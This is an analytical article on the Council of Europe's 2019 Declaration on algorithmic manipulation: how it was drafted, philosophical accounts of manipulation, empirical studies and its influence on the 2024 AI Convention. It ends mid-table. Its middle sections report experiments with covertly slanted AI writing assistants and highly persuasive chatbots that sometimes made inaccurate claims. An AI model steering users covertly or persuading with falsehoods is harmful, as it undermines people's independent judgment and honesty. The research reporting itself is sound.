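# The Council of Europe's 2019 Declaration on the Manipulative Capabilities of Algorithmic Processes

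## What the Declaration says and how it was written

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* is a three-page, non-binding political statement about machine learning and people's freedom to make up their own minds. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 13 February 2019. In it, the governments of 47 states warn that algorithms trained on people's data can influence what those people feel, think and choose, sometimes without their noticing. The governments consider this a threat to individual rights and democracy, and encourage one another to respond with research, public debate and law.

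### The Council of Europe and its instruments

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg. Ten states founded it in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 47 members in 2019 and has had 46 since it expelled Russia in 2022. Every EU country belongs to it, as do Turkey, Ukraine and Switzerland, but it is separate from the European Union. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that bind companies and citizens directly. Its strongest tool is the treaty, which binds only states that ratify it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, under which individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights.

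The Committee of Ministers is the organisation's decision-making body. It formally consists of the member states' foreign ministers, but their deputies in Strasbourg do most of the work. The deputies adopted the Declaration at their 1337th meeting, together with a declaration on the finances of quality journalism, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 13 February 2019* (2019).

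A recommendation ranks below a treaty and, like a declaration, does not bind governments. But it rests on Article 15.b of the organisation's Statute, which allows the Committee of Ministers to ask governments what they have done about it. A declaration has no such provision for follow-up. The Declaration's language is mild, and it prohibits nothing. The ministers "draw attention", "encourage", "underline" and "stress". Some readers took it to be stronger. The International Justice Resource Center, for example, in *Council of Europe Adopts Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Personal Autonomy*, reported a warning that the technologies the Declaration covers "must not be used to unduly influence" people.

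### From the first proposal to the draft of November 2018

A committee of experts, MSI-AUT, drafted the Declaration. The Committee of Ministers set it up for 2018 and 2019. Its mandate, the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on human rights dimensions of automated data processing*, gave it 13 members. Seven represented governments or member states, and the organisation's Secretary General appointed the other six as independent experts. Luukas Ilves of the Lisbon Council, a think tank, chaired the committee. Its members included the legal scholar Karen Yeung, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Joe McNamee of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Officials of the European Commission and staff of companies such as Google attended without a vote. The committee answered to the CDMSI, a steering committee on media and information society where governments are represented.

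The mandate asked the experts to follow up an earlier study of algorithms and human rights, possibly with a new standard, but did not mention manipulation. The idea of a separate text came up at their first meeting, on 6 and 7 March 2018. The experts discussed a document, "possibly a declaration", on the power of algorithms to manipulate how opinions form, how media environments look and how democratic processes run, according to the minutes, the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018). They wanted it to rest on Article 9 of the Convention as well as Article 10, and to address "cognitive sovereignty". The minutes do not define this term, but it must mean something like a person's control over their own thinking.

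The choice of article matters legally because a state would have much less room to excuse manipulation if it violated Article 9 than if it violated Article 10. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to hold opinions, and lets states restrict expression for listed reasons such as public safety. Article 9 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets states limit how people manifest a religion or belief, but the Convention provides no exception for thought itself.

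The project began before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users for political targeting. The Observer and The New York Times published their main reports on 17 March 2018, ten days after the experts' meeting closed. However, the minutes of the meeting are dated 27 March, when the scandal was in the news, so it may have influenced their wording. The scandal certainly drew attention to the subject. Digital Watch (2018), a newsletter on internet policy, attributed that month's spike in privacy-related web searches to it.

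On 12 April the steering committee's bureau, its executive group, backed the plan. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 13th meeting* (2018) assigns the first draft to the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, rather than to the thirteen experts. The bureau also referred back to Article 10, which it credited with protecting "the freedom to form your opinion". Article 10 does not contain those words and refers only to holding opinions. The difference is awkward because manipulation interferes with how people form opinions, and someone who has been covertly steered to an opinion still holds it.

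The full steering committee supported the idea in June. Its minutes, the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report* (2018), describe tracking tools that can go beyond prediction and "manipulate and control" how people act as consumers, citizens and voters. The quoted words reappear in paragraph 8 of the Declaration.

In September the experts decided that the first draft tried to do too much. They cut it to four messages, which the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018) lists:

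- Data raise problems that go beyond privacy and the protection of personal data.
- The aggregation of data changes the environment even for people who gain nothing from the technology.
- Researchers need to explore the "possible manipulative effects" of algorithmic processing.
- Governments need to check whether their election rules still work.

Manipulation, the subject of the Declaration's title, thus came third, as a matter for further study. According to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 14th meeting* (2018), the bureau agreed with the substance in October but asked for a style that policy makers and the public could understand. The adopted text may still be too difficult for those readers.

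### What the governments changed

The experts' version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2018), is dated 16 November. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Annotated Agenda* (2018), the steering committee was due to debate it on 28 November, and members had already sent written comments. The committee approved the text at that meeting after "some textual amendments". The approved version is Appendix IV of the minutes, a second *Abridged meeting report* (2018) from the Council of Europe. Including the adopted text, there are three versions to compare.

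| Passage | Experts' draft, 16 November 2018 | Steering committee, 30 November 2018 | Adopted text, 13 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 4, on what some people undergo | "computational experimentation" | "behavioural experimentation" | as on 30 November |
| Paragraph 8, on what machine learning can influence | a "course of action" | also "emotions and thoughts" | as on 30 November |
| Request (d), on legal guarantees | "appropriate measures" against "interference" | "appropriate and proportionate measures" against "illegitimate interference" | as on 30 November |
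| Request (e), on algorithmic tools in commerce and politics | "may be used" | "are widely used" | as on 30 November |
| Request for academic research | "must", twice | "should", twice | as on 30 November |
| Five other passages, among them the one on elections | "must" | "must" | "should" |
| Opening warning, on the data that systems use | "massive amounts of" data | "massive amounts of" data | data, with no mention of amount |
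| Request for stronger oversight | abuse of "monopolies" | abuse of "monopolies" | abuse of "position of market power"; "design" joins the activities to oversee |

A month after the adoption, Patrick Penninckx, head of the organisation's Information Society Department, thanked the experts for a text that the ministers had adopted "swiftly and without change", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019). His remark is fair about the substance but literally wrong, since the last three rows of the table contain changes made after the steering committee approved the text.

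It is less clear who made those late changes. Government representatives on the steering committee can propose new wording directly to the Committee of Ministers, as the digital rights group Access Now points out in *Algorithmic accountability*. There is also a preparatory stage. The draft of the Council of Europe's *Declaration on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) +20 review* (2024) went to the GR-H, a working group of the deputies, about two weeks before the deputies themselves took it up. If the 2019 text took the same route, delegates could have edited it there. A careful official in the Secretariat could also have made the changes.

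The seven changes from "must" to "should" are weak evidence that governments softened the text. They look more like corrections to the legal wording. A text without binding force cannot oblige anyone, so "should" is the accurate word. The one remaining "must" is in paragraph 1, where the ministers recall that states must secure the rights in the Convention, which is a binding duty.

Several other edits strengthened the text. The ministers claimed more for machine learning than the experts had by writing "emotions and thoughts" in paragraph 8. They also wrote "are widely used", stating as fact what the experts had presented as a possibility. They replaced "monopolies" with "position of market power", which sounds softer but covers more firms, because a company can have market power and still face competitors. The ministers did narrow request (d). "Illegitimate" leaves ordinary persuasion outside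 the legal guarantees, and "proportionate" limits what a state may do in the name of protecting minds. Both words are familiar from human rights law and guard against a government suppressing political speech by calling it manipulation.

The reference to Article 9 was dropped before these amendments. The draft of 16 November already named neither Article 9 nor Article 10, and the adopted text names neither. Paragraph 1 cites the Convention as a whole. "Cognitive sovereignty" still appears once, in the passage on research, and its near-synonym "cognitive autonomy" appears once, in paragraph 9. The ministers define neither term. They also refer to a "right of human beings to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems", but no article of the Convention contains a right in those words, and the ministers do not say which article they derive it from.

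### The argument in paragraphs 4 to 9

The first three paragraphs are preamble, and the third describes how advanced technology can benefit autonomy and "human flourishing". The argument for concern starts in paragraph 4 and has six steps.

1. People hand over data, some of it personal, in return for small conveniences, and few know how much their everyday devices collect (paragraph 4). The data train systems that rank search results, predict and shape preferences, alter flows of information and sometimes subject people to behavioural experiments. The ministers assert all of this.

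2. From data that are easy to obtain, computers can infer "intimate and detailed information" about individuals (paragraph 6). This too is an assertion.

3. Such inferences make it possible to sort people into categories, which reinforces segregation and discrimination, and to micro-target them, that is, to choose messages for individuals or small groups according to their profiles (paragraph 6). The ministers assert the sorting and the targeting. They add only that targeting "may" profoundly affect people's lives.

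4. Developers build systems to find the best solution within set parameters. At scale, such optimisation "inevitably" favours some values over others, and so reshapes the setting in which everyone takes in information and decides, including people who never use the system (paragraph 7). The ministers assert the reshaping. What the targeted use of aggregated data does to human rights beyond privacy they call "understudied".

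5. Machine-learning tools have a "growing capacity" to influence emotions and thoughts and to change what a person was going to do, "sometimes subliminally" (paragraph 8), which means through something the person does not consciously perceive. This is an assertion with no qualifier except "sometimes". The ministers add that the danger to democratic societies has "only recently become apparent", and that power goes to whoever runs such tools without democratic control, whether a public body or a private company.

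6. Personalised persuasion below the level of awareness "may have significant effects" on people's cognitive autonomy (paragraph 9). The ministers call these effects "underexplored". If the effects are real, the damage goes beyond individual rights, because human rights, democracy and the rule of law all rest on the belief that humans are equal and "independent moral agents".

Paragraph 5, which is somewhat separate from this chain, lists the people most at risk: children, members of marginalised communities who face language or other barriers, and people with unusually large digital footprints.

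The argument depends most on its fifth step, where the ministers move from predicting a choice to altering it within a single sentence. A company could know a great deal about a voter, place her correctly in a category, send her a message written for that category, and still not change her mind. The ministers cite no study to support this step and give no example of subliminal influence by an algorithm. Apart from the Convention, they refer only to three of their own earlier recommendations. The claim is empirical, and researchers dispute it.

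The fourth step is easier to defend because it doesn't require a manipulator. A system that only maximises clicks or viewing time can change which news a whole town talks about, and this affects even residents without an account. But this is a different complaint from manipulation, since nobody has singled out those residents or exploited their weaknesses. The ministers acknowledge that the new environment may benefit some groups and harm others.

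In the sixth step, the ministers ground the three pillars in a *belief* in independent moral agency, but they do not separate two dangers to this belief, which need different remedies. Effective large-scale manipulation would make the belief less true. The belief could also weaken if people came to think that algorithms steer their neighbours' votes, whether or not the algorithms do.

The hedging is also uneven. In paragraph 9 the ministers write that the effects "cannot be underestimated". They then announce a "growing threat" without qualification, but in the last lines they describe the whole concern as "possibly underestimated". Most of their requests could be defended as precaution, since governments need not wait for proof of harm before they pay for research or open a debate. That defence works less well for new legal guarantees, which need a fairly exact idea of what they guard against.

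### What the ministers ask of governments

Five requests, lettered (a) to (e), address the threat directly. The first is for someone at senior level to take charge of the problem, because it tends to fall between the mandates of existing authorities.

Request (b) is for governments to consider protection that goes beyond "current notions of personal data protection and privacy". The reasoning goes back to the fourth step. Data protection law covers information about an identified or identifiable person. A model trained on anonymous or aggregated data may fall outside that law and still shape what a person sees, even if nobody collected that person's data. Request (b) was the only one the Council of Europe quoted when it announced the Declaration on its website on 14 February 2019.

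Under (d), governments should ensure effective legal guarantees against illegitimate interference. Under (e), they should teach critical digital literacy and make the public aware of how much data devices and platforms generate and of the commercial, political and military uses of algorithmic tools.

The ministers make further requests outside the lettered list. They ask governments to assess whether they need stronger rules for overseeing algorithmic tools, from design to use, and to promote research into the good these technologies can do, especially for people whom existing services neglect. They also want academics to produce independent, interdisciplinary evidence on how algorithms enhance or interfere with cognitive sovereignty. That research should cover people of all ages and backgrounds and examine their emotional well-being and political choices as well as their behaviour as consumers.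 The other requests may depend most on this one, because the ministers often call the effects of algorithms unexplored.

The recommendations on elections are more specific. Governments should review their rules on political communication so that voters have access to comparable levels of information across the political spectrum and are protected against manipulation. Voters should also know about "political redlining". The term comes from the American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which lenders marked in red on a map. In politics, it means that a campaign speaks only to the people it is most likely to influence. The voters it skips are also worse off, even though nobody has manipulated them, because they never hear the campaign's case and so cannot answer it.

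In request (c), the ministers ask governments to start open and inclusive public debates to provide guidance on where to draw the line between "permissible persuasion" and "unacceptable manipulation". They do not draw the line themselves, but they say manipulation may be influence that is subliminal, exploits existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the "independence and authenticity" of a person's decision.

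The Declaration joins the three marks with "and/or", so one can be enough. It says manipulation "may take the form" of them, so the list is illustrative and not a definition. The marks also differ a good deal in how much they cover. The first depends on whether the person perceives the influence. The second applies whether or not the person perceives it, and read literally it covers a shopkeeper who prices a shirt at 19.99. The third comes close to restating the harm, since a reader must already know what an independent and authentic decision is to apply it.

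## Whether algorithms can influence people unnoticed, and when that is manipulation

The Declaration depends on two disputed premises. The philosophical premise is that influence people do not notice, or that works on their weaknesses, is wrong in a way that ordinary persuasion is not. The empirical premise is that algorithms can influence people in this way, with fine-grained tailoring to each person. Experiments since 2019 have produced a good deal of evidence on the empirical premise, and this evidence supports some parts of it much better than others.

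### Is hidden influence the problem?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion. A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can argue that summer evenings bring more customers, or offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can weigh what she offers and refuse. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them, but they still understand what is happening and why they give in. People who are manipulated do not see the influence, so they cannot weigh it or defend themselves.

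In one example, friends parade martinis in front of a man who ought not to drink, and he gives in. In another, friends who want to keep him sober post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he will see them. For Susser and colleagues, only the friends who post the articles manipulate him, although they do him good, because he doesn't know he is acting on their plan. He loses authorship of his decision because he cannot deliberate competently about an influence he is unaware of, and he may not be able to endorse the result as his own.

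Defining manipulation as hidden influence gives some content to the Declaration's vaguest mark of manipulation, encroachment on the "independence and authenticity" of a decision. It also supports the mark of subliminal influence, though "subliminal" is too narrow a word, because influence can be hidden without being subliminal. For example, a voter may read every line of an advert without knowing that a campaign sent it because her profile suggested she was anxious. Susser and colleagues treat the remaining mark, exploiting vulnerabilities or biases, as the usual means of manipulation but not a necessary one, though targeting makes it worse. They require only that the influence be hidden and that the manipulator intend it. A ranking system that shifts opinions as a side effect therefore falls outside their definition.

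The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that people manipulate each other openly. He borrows the case of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York. The father tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. Such a guilt trip can be obvious to its target. Klenk adds a digital case in which Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why she gets them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt that she should stay childless.

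Susser and colleagues argue that when pressure is open, either the target cannot resist it and is coerced, or she can resist it and has merely acted on a bad reason. This division seems too simple for Zaire's case, since nobody has coerced her and it is hard to say what reason the adverts gave her.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has done the same thing. That shifts responsibility to the victims and makes public education look like a complete solution. The objection weakens Susser and colleagues' definition more than their practical advice, which is to judge what the influencer tried to do, whether or not it worked.

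Klenk argues that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and do not care whether their method reveals reasons for it to that person. He first called this "carelessness", but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he changed the word to "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested lazy people and not clever schemers. On his account, manipulators need not hide their influence, so manipulation need not be subliminal. The account better explains why exploiting biases is associated with manipulation, since it is a typical way to get a result without giving reasons. It may also cover the designers of a feed that shows whatever keeps people scrolling. But Klenk does not think manipulation is always wrong, since parents of small children do it constantly. His account therefore cannot supply the line the ministers wanted between permissible persuasion and *unacceptable* manipulation.

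A more basic difficulty is that nearly all persuasion works partly through bias and emotion. A charity, for example, shows one child's face because a face moves people more than a statistic does. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* points out that much influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that not all of this influence is manipulation. For the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. Susser and colleagues object that how much engagement is sufficient is a question of values. Their test is whether people can guess roughly why a message is there and how it works. Smokers can do this with the frightening pictures on cigarette packets, but they could not if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

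Exploiting biases is thus too broad a criterion to suffice on its own, though the Declaration's "and/or" allows it to. In *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, Faraoni (2023) counts influence as manipulation only if it is hidden *and* exploits weaknesses in how people decide. This narrower definition has a real drawback, since it would excuse Zaire's advertisers. It is probably still better for a legal rule, because a government that could forbid open appeals to emotion could forbid most political speech.

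### What researchers knew in 2019

The empirical premise depends on whether, in each experiment, people failed to notice the influence, whether the influence was personalised, and whether it changed what people did or only what they said they thought.

Two experiments on Facebook users were well known when the ministers wrote. In January 2012 researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week, withholding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but the difference was about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. The main ethical criticism was that the researchers had not asked users for informed consent. Counting emotional words is also a poor measure of mood, since people may echo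 their friends' vocabulary without feeling anything.

In 2017 Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell reported on adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used Facebook likes to find audiences with a certain personality trait, such as extraversion, and matched the adverts to that trait. The matched adverts got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. These gains are relative to the very small share of people who click or buy at all. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's delivery system, rather than chance, decided which members of an audience saw which advert, so the people who saw the matched version may have been more likely to buy anyway.

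Neither experiment measured a political opinion or a vote. Susser and colleagues considered Cambridge Analytica's methods manipulative but called the extent of their effect a mystery.

### Writing assistants with a slant

The clearest evidence of unnoticed influence now comes from software that suggests the next words as someone types. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which the experimenters had covertly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. The slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

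Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, about standardised tests in schools, people who wrote with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect, so the information alone does not explain the result. In the other experiment, the team had recorded participants' opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks earlier, and again found a shift towards the assistant's side.

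Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) uses 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions to explain how writers can be influenced without noticing. Reading and judging suggestions becomes a central part of the work and displaces some of the writer's own thinking. Writers still feel in full control because they can edit the final text.

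None of this is strictly subliminal, since people can read every suggestion on the screen, but they miss its effect on them. Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and neither group's views shifted any less. The participants who knew beforehand resemble Zaire, which supports Klenk's position, though Susser and colleagues could answer that knowing a tool is biased is different from understanding how it works on you. The finding also casts doubt on the digital literacy that the ministers recommend, at least when it consists only of telling people about a danger.

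These findings have limits, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, and Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects. But the influence can affect readers as well as the writer. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted found the writers of those paragraphs more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many such distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. In another test with 8,798 readers, AI writing was more persuasive when the AI distorted more.

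### Re-ordered feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X, formerly Twitter, which 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed in the summer of 2024. After three days with unaltered feeds, a browser extension re-ordered some participants' feeds for a week. It used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For one group, the extension moved an average of about 85 of these posts a day far down the feed. For another, it moved about 11 a day up, choosing posts that fitted the user's own politics. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were not altered.

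Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. It rose by 2.11 degrees among those who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 among those who saw more. Both results were only just statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of change in American polarisation. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so this comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than they are known to be. Anger changed by about five points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but the difference was gone by the final survey. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing.

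The ministers were therefore right to add "emotions" to paragraph 8, though the effect on emotions seems brief. The experiment also supports their claim that a ranking system can change the setting in which people form views without singling anyone out. The effect seems to depend on which posts are chosen. Piccardi and colleagues recount that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no evidence that a simple chronological feed changed polarisation or political attitudes.

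### Chatbots that argue in the open

Personalisation has been less effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models were given the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the average effect, and no method added more than one point.

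Facts had a much larger effect. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Recasting an argument in moral terms, a technique psychologists had recommended, worked less well than the simple instruction to persuade. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

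This is strong evidence against the popular picture of micro-targeting, but it does not quite refute it. A platform with years of someone's clicks has more information about that person than these models had. And any chatbot responds to what a person has just typed, so even the "unpersonalised" conversations were partly tailored to the individual, unlike a leaflet.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest result on behaviour. It compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Of the people who began on the opposite side, the AI won over 48%, while the various groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34%. In a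 separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Its lead vanished when the experimenters limited it to human speed and length, though by then the debaters had also received extra coaching.

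| Experiment | Did people miss the influence? | Was it personalised? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook emotions, 2014 | Yes | No | Behaviour: words in users' own posts |
| Personality-matched adverts, 2017 | They saw the advert but not why they got it | Yes, by inferred personality | Behaviour: clicks and purchases |
| Jakesch and colleagues, 2023 | The experimenters concealed the slant | No | Written and stated opinions |
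| Williams-Ceci's team, as Dolan reports, 2026 | Mostly | No | Stated opinions |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly | Slightly, by political side | Stated feelings, with no significant change in engagement |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No, the chatbot argued in plain view | In some conditions, with little gain | Stated opinions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No, the AI argued in plain view | Not tested separately | Stated opinions and real donations |

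Only the experiment with personality-matched adverts comes close to the ministers' full claim of personalised influence that changes what people do without their noticing, but it also has the most serious design flaw of the experiments.

### Where believers and sceptics part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether small average effects matter. Those who think they do argue that a shift of two degrees of warmth, or half a point on a scale, could decide a close election if it occurred across millions of people. Sceptics reply that effects fade, that people outside a paid experiment may not sit through nine minutes of political argument, and that rival campaigns will use the same tools and partly cancel each other out.

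The point about rivals applies well to campaigns but poorly to platforms. Two parties can both buy chatbots, but a feed or an email program's built-in writing assistant has only one owner. If it is slanted, it is slanted the same way for all its users, and nobody pushes back against a slant that nobody has noticed. Small effects are most worrying on platforms. Experiments lasting one session or one week cannot show whether these effects add up over months of use, which is the important unknown.

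The other disagreement is whether open persuasion by AI is now the larger concern. The results on donations suggest that it is, but comparing effect sizes gives a less clear answer. Hidden influence produced a shift of half a point on a five-point scale. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, which is no smaller than the roughly ten points that an open argument achieved. The topics and scales differ too much to rank the two, but the effect of hidden influence is not negligible.

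Open argument raises a problem the ministers did not foresee. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to score possible replies by how persuasive they were likely to be, and had chatbots send the highest-scoring one each time. On Klenk's account that looks like manipulation, because the method selects replies for their effect, regardless of whether they give anyone a good reason. Susser and colleagues would object only if the chatbot deceived people. It might often do so, since Hackenburg's team estimated that almost 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate. But instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so a developer could probably remove many of the falsehoods and keep most of the effect. A campaign could then have a chatbot that is honest, open about its purpose and more persuasive than a champion debater, yet has none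 of the Declaration's three marks of manipulation.

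## From the Declaration to the Council of Europe's AI Convention

The Declaration has no follow-up procedure, so its effect inside the Council of Europe depends on what later texts took from it. The most important of these texts is the AI Convention of 2024, a treaty that, once in force, will bind the states that ratify it. Citations alone are a poor guide to the Declaration's influence, because some later texts cite it but use little of it, and one repeats whole arguments from it without mentioning it.

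### Election advice and a sister text

In 2019 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wrote a joint report on digital technologies and elections with the Council's directorate for the information society. Paragraph 71 of the report quotes the Declaration's passage on elections almost in full. That passage is the most practical part of the Declaration, because a government can make sure that voters hear from all parties, and warn them about political redlining, without first settling whether algorithms influence anyone subliminally. The citation is not quite independent, since the directorate included the department that had looked after the drafting of the Declaration.

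The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, does not cite the Declaration, but much of it is similar. The ministers repeat their argument about optimisation and their concern for people whose data nobody has processed. They also warn of "highly personalised manipulation" and want the public to know that algorithms can "manipulate, exploit, deceive".

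The Recommendation resembles the Declaration because the same expert committee, MSI-AUT, worked on both at once. MSI-AUT drafted the Declaration and, according to the title page of the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights* (2018), also finalised that draft of the Recommendation. The Council of Europe's minutes show that the steering committee approved the draft Declaration in November 2018 and, at the same meeting, commented on the guidelines that became the Recommendation. The Recommendation is therefore better evidence of what the experts thought than of any influence the Declaration had.

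The Recommendation is also stronger than the Declaration, which only observes that companies sometimes experiment on people. The Recommendation asks states to require a human rights impact assessment before any experiment likely to have significant effects on rights, to have experimenters seek participants' informed consent, and to prohibit experiments designed to deceive or exploit. Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions would probably not have met the consent requirement. The Recommendation also lists freedom of thought, an Article 9 right that the Declaration omits, among the rights at stake.

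The Recommendation is weak on micro-targeting. Companies whose micro-targeting creates high risks "should have the possibility" to consult the authorities about it, which offers them advice but hardly restricts them. But governments should report to one another within the Committee of Ministers on how they carry out the Recommendation.

### A possible ban on covert manipulation

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The resulting *Feasibility Study* (Council of Europe, 2020) cites the Declaration twice. It first remarks that the ministers defined none of their terms. It later includes the Declaration in a list of the organisation's earlier work, with a footnote quoting the request for stronger oversight of algorithmic tools.

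The footnote misquotes the Declaration. It has "abuses of economic power" where the ministers wrote "abuse of position of market power", perhaps because someone translated the French version back into English. This small error and the brevity of both citations suggest that CAHAI did not study the Declaration closely.

The study nevertheless contains the strongest proposal on manipulation in any of these texts. CAHAI suggested that states consider a ban or moratorium where an AI application poses significant or unknown risks and existing law cannot reduce them enough. Its examples of uses that might cross such a "red line" include "AI-enabled covert manipulation of individuals", mass surveillance and social scoring. CAHAI would still have allowed exceptional uses that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. It also gave a reason for states to agree on red lines together: a country that bans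 something alone will be accused of handicapping its own companies.

CAHAI also discussed the manipulation of voters, including their "illegal micro-targeting". It argued that non-binding texts depend on the goodwill of those involved, which is as true of the Declaration as of any company's code of ethics.

The Alan Turing Institute in London prepared an introduction to the study for the public consultation. In this introduction, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) state as fact that "data-driven behavioural manipulation" has raised the revenues of large platforms and fostered distrust and polarisation. The experiments on re-ordered feeds only partly support the claim about polarisation.

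### What the Convention requires

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over from CAHAI in 2022 and negotiated the treaty. Its chair was Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who had also chaired the steering committee when it approved the draft Declaration. He therefore knew the Declaration well, which makes its influence on the treaty more plausible but does not prove it, since a chair cannot write a treaty alone.

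The Convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024), does not cite the Declaration, but its explanatory report does (Council of Europe, 2024). The report lists the Declaration first among seven sets of instruments that the negotiators took into account. The list is roughly chronological, so this position reflects the Declaration's date, not its importance. The drafters do not say what they took from any of the seven, so the documented influence is minimal.

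Article 5(2) of the AI Convention is the provision closest to the Declaration. It requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures that seek to protect" its democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and "their ability to freely form opinions". Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights mentions holding opinions but not forming them, so the AI Convention's express reference to forming them is an advance.

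But the duty is loose. "Maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has, and "seek to" requires it to try but not to succeed. The ministers' 2019 *right* to form opinions independently of automated systems became an *ability* in 2024, which fits the drafters' statement in the explanatory report that the treaty creates no new human rights. The ability also appears only as part of democratic processes, so Article 5(2) gives little protection to someone whom an algorithm manipulates into buying a product. The drafters add that the article leaves existing standards on political advertising unchanged.

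The sofa buyer has to rely on Article 7, which requires each party to adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI. The article is one sentence long and does not mention manipulation, but in the explanatory report the drafters justify the reference to autonomy by citing AI's capacity for "imitation and manipulation". A court could take the report into account, but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

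Only Article 16(4) remains of the red lines. If a state considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". Each state therefore decides which uses are incompatible, and it has to consider a ban but not impose one. The negotiators named no examples, dropping covert manipulation along with the others. States also lost the advantage CAHAI had seen in acting together, because each now makes the assessment alone.

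Under Article 3(1), states must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, including social media platforms and most AI developers, Article 3(1)(b) requires states only to "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. Each state must declare how it will do so, and may change its declaration at any time. It can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to these companies in full, or it can take "other appropriate measures". Those other measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation, according to the explanatory report.

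States also don't have to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic processes. This exemption could cover a security service's covert influence campaign, even though the ministers were worried in 2019 about public bodies as well as companies.

| Subject | Recommendation, April 2020 | CAHAI study, December 2020 | AI Convention, 2024 |
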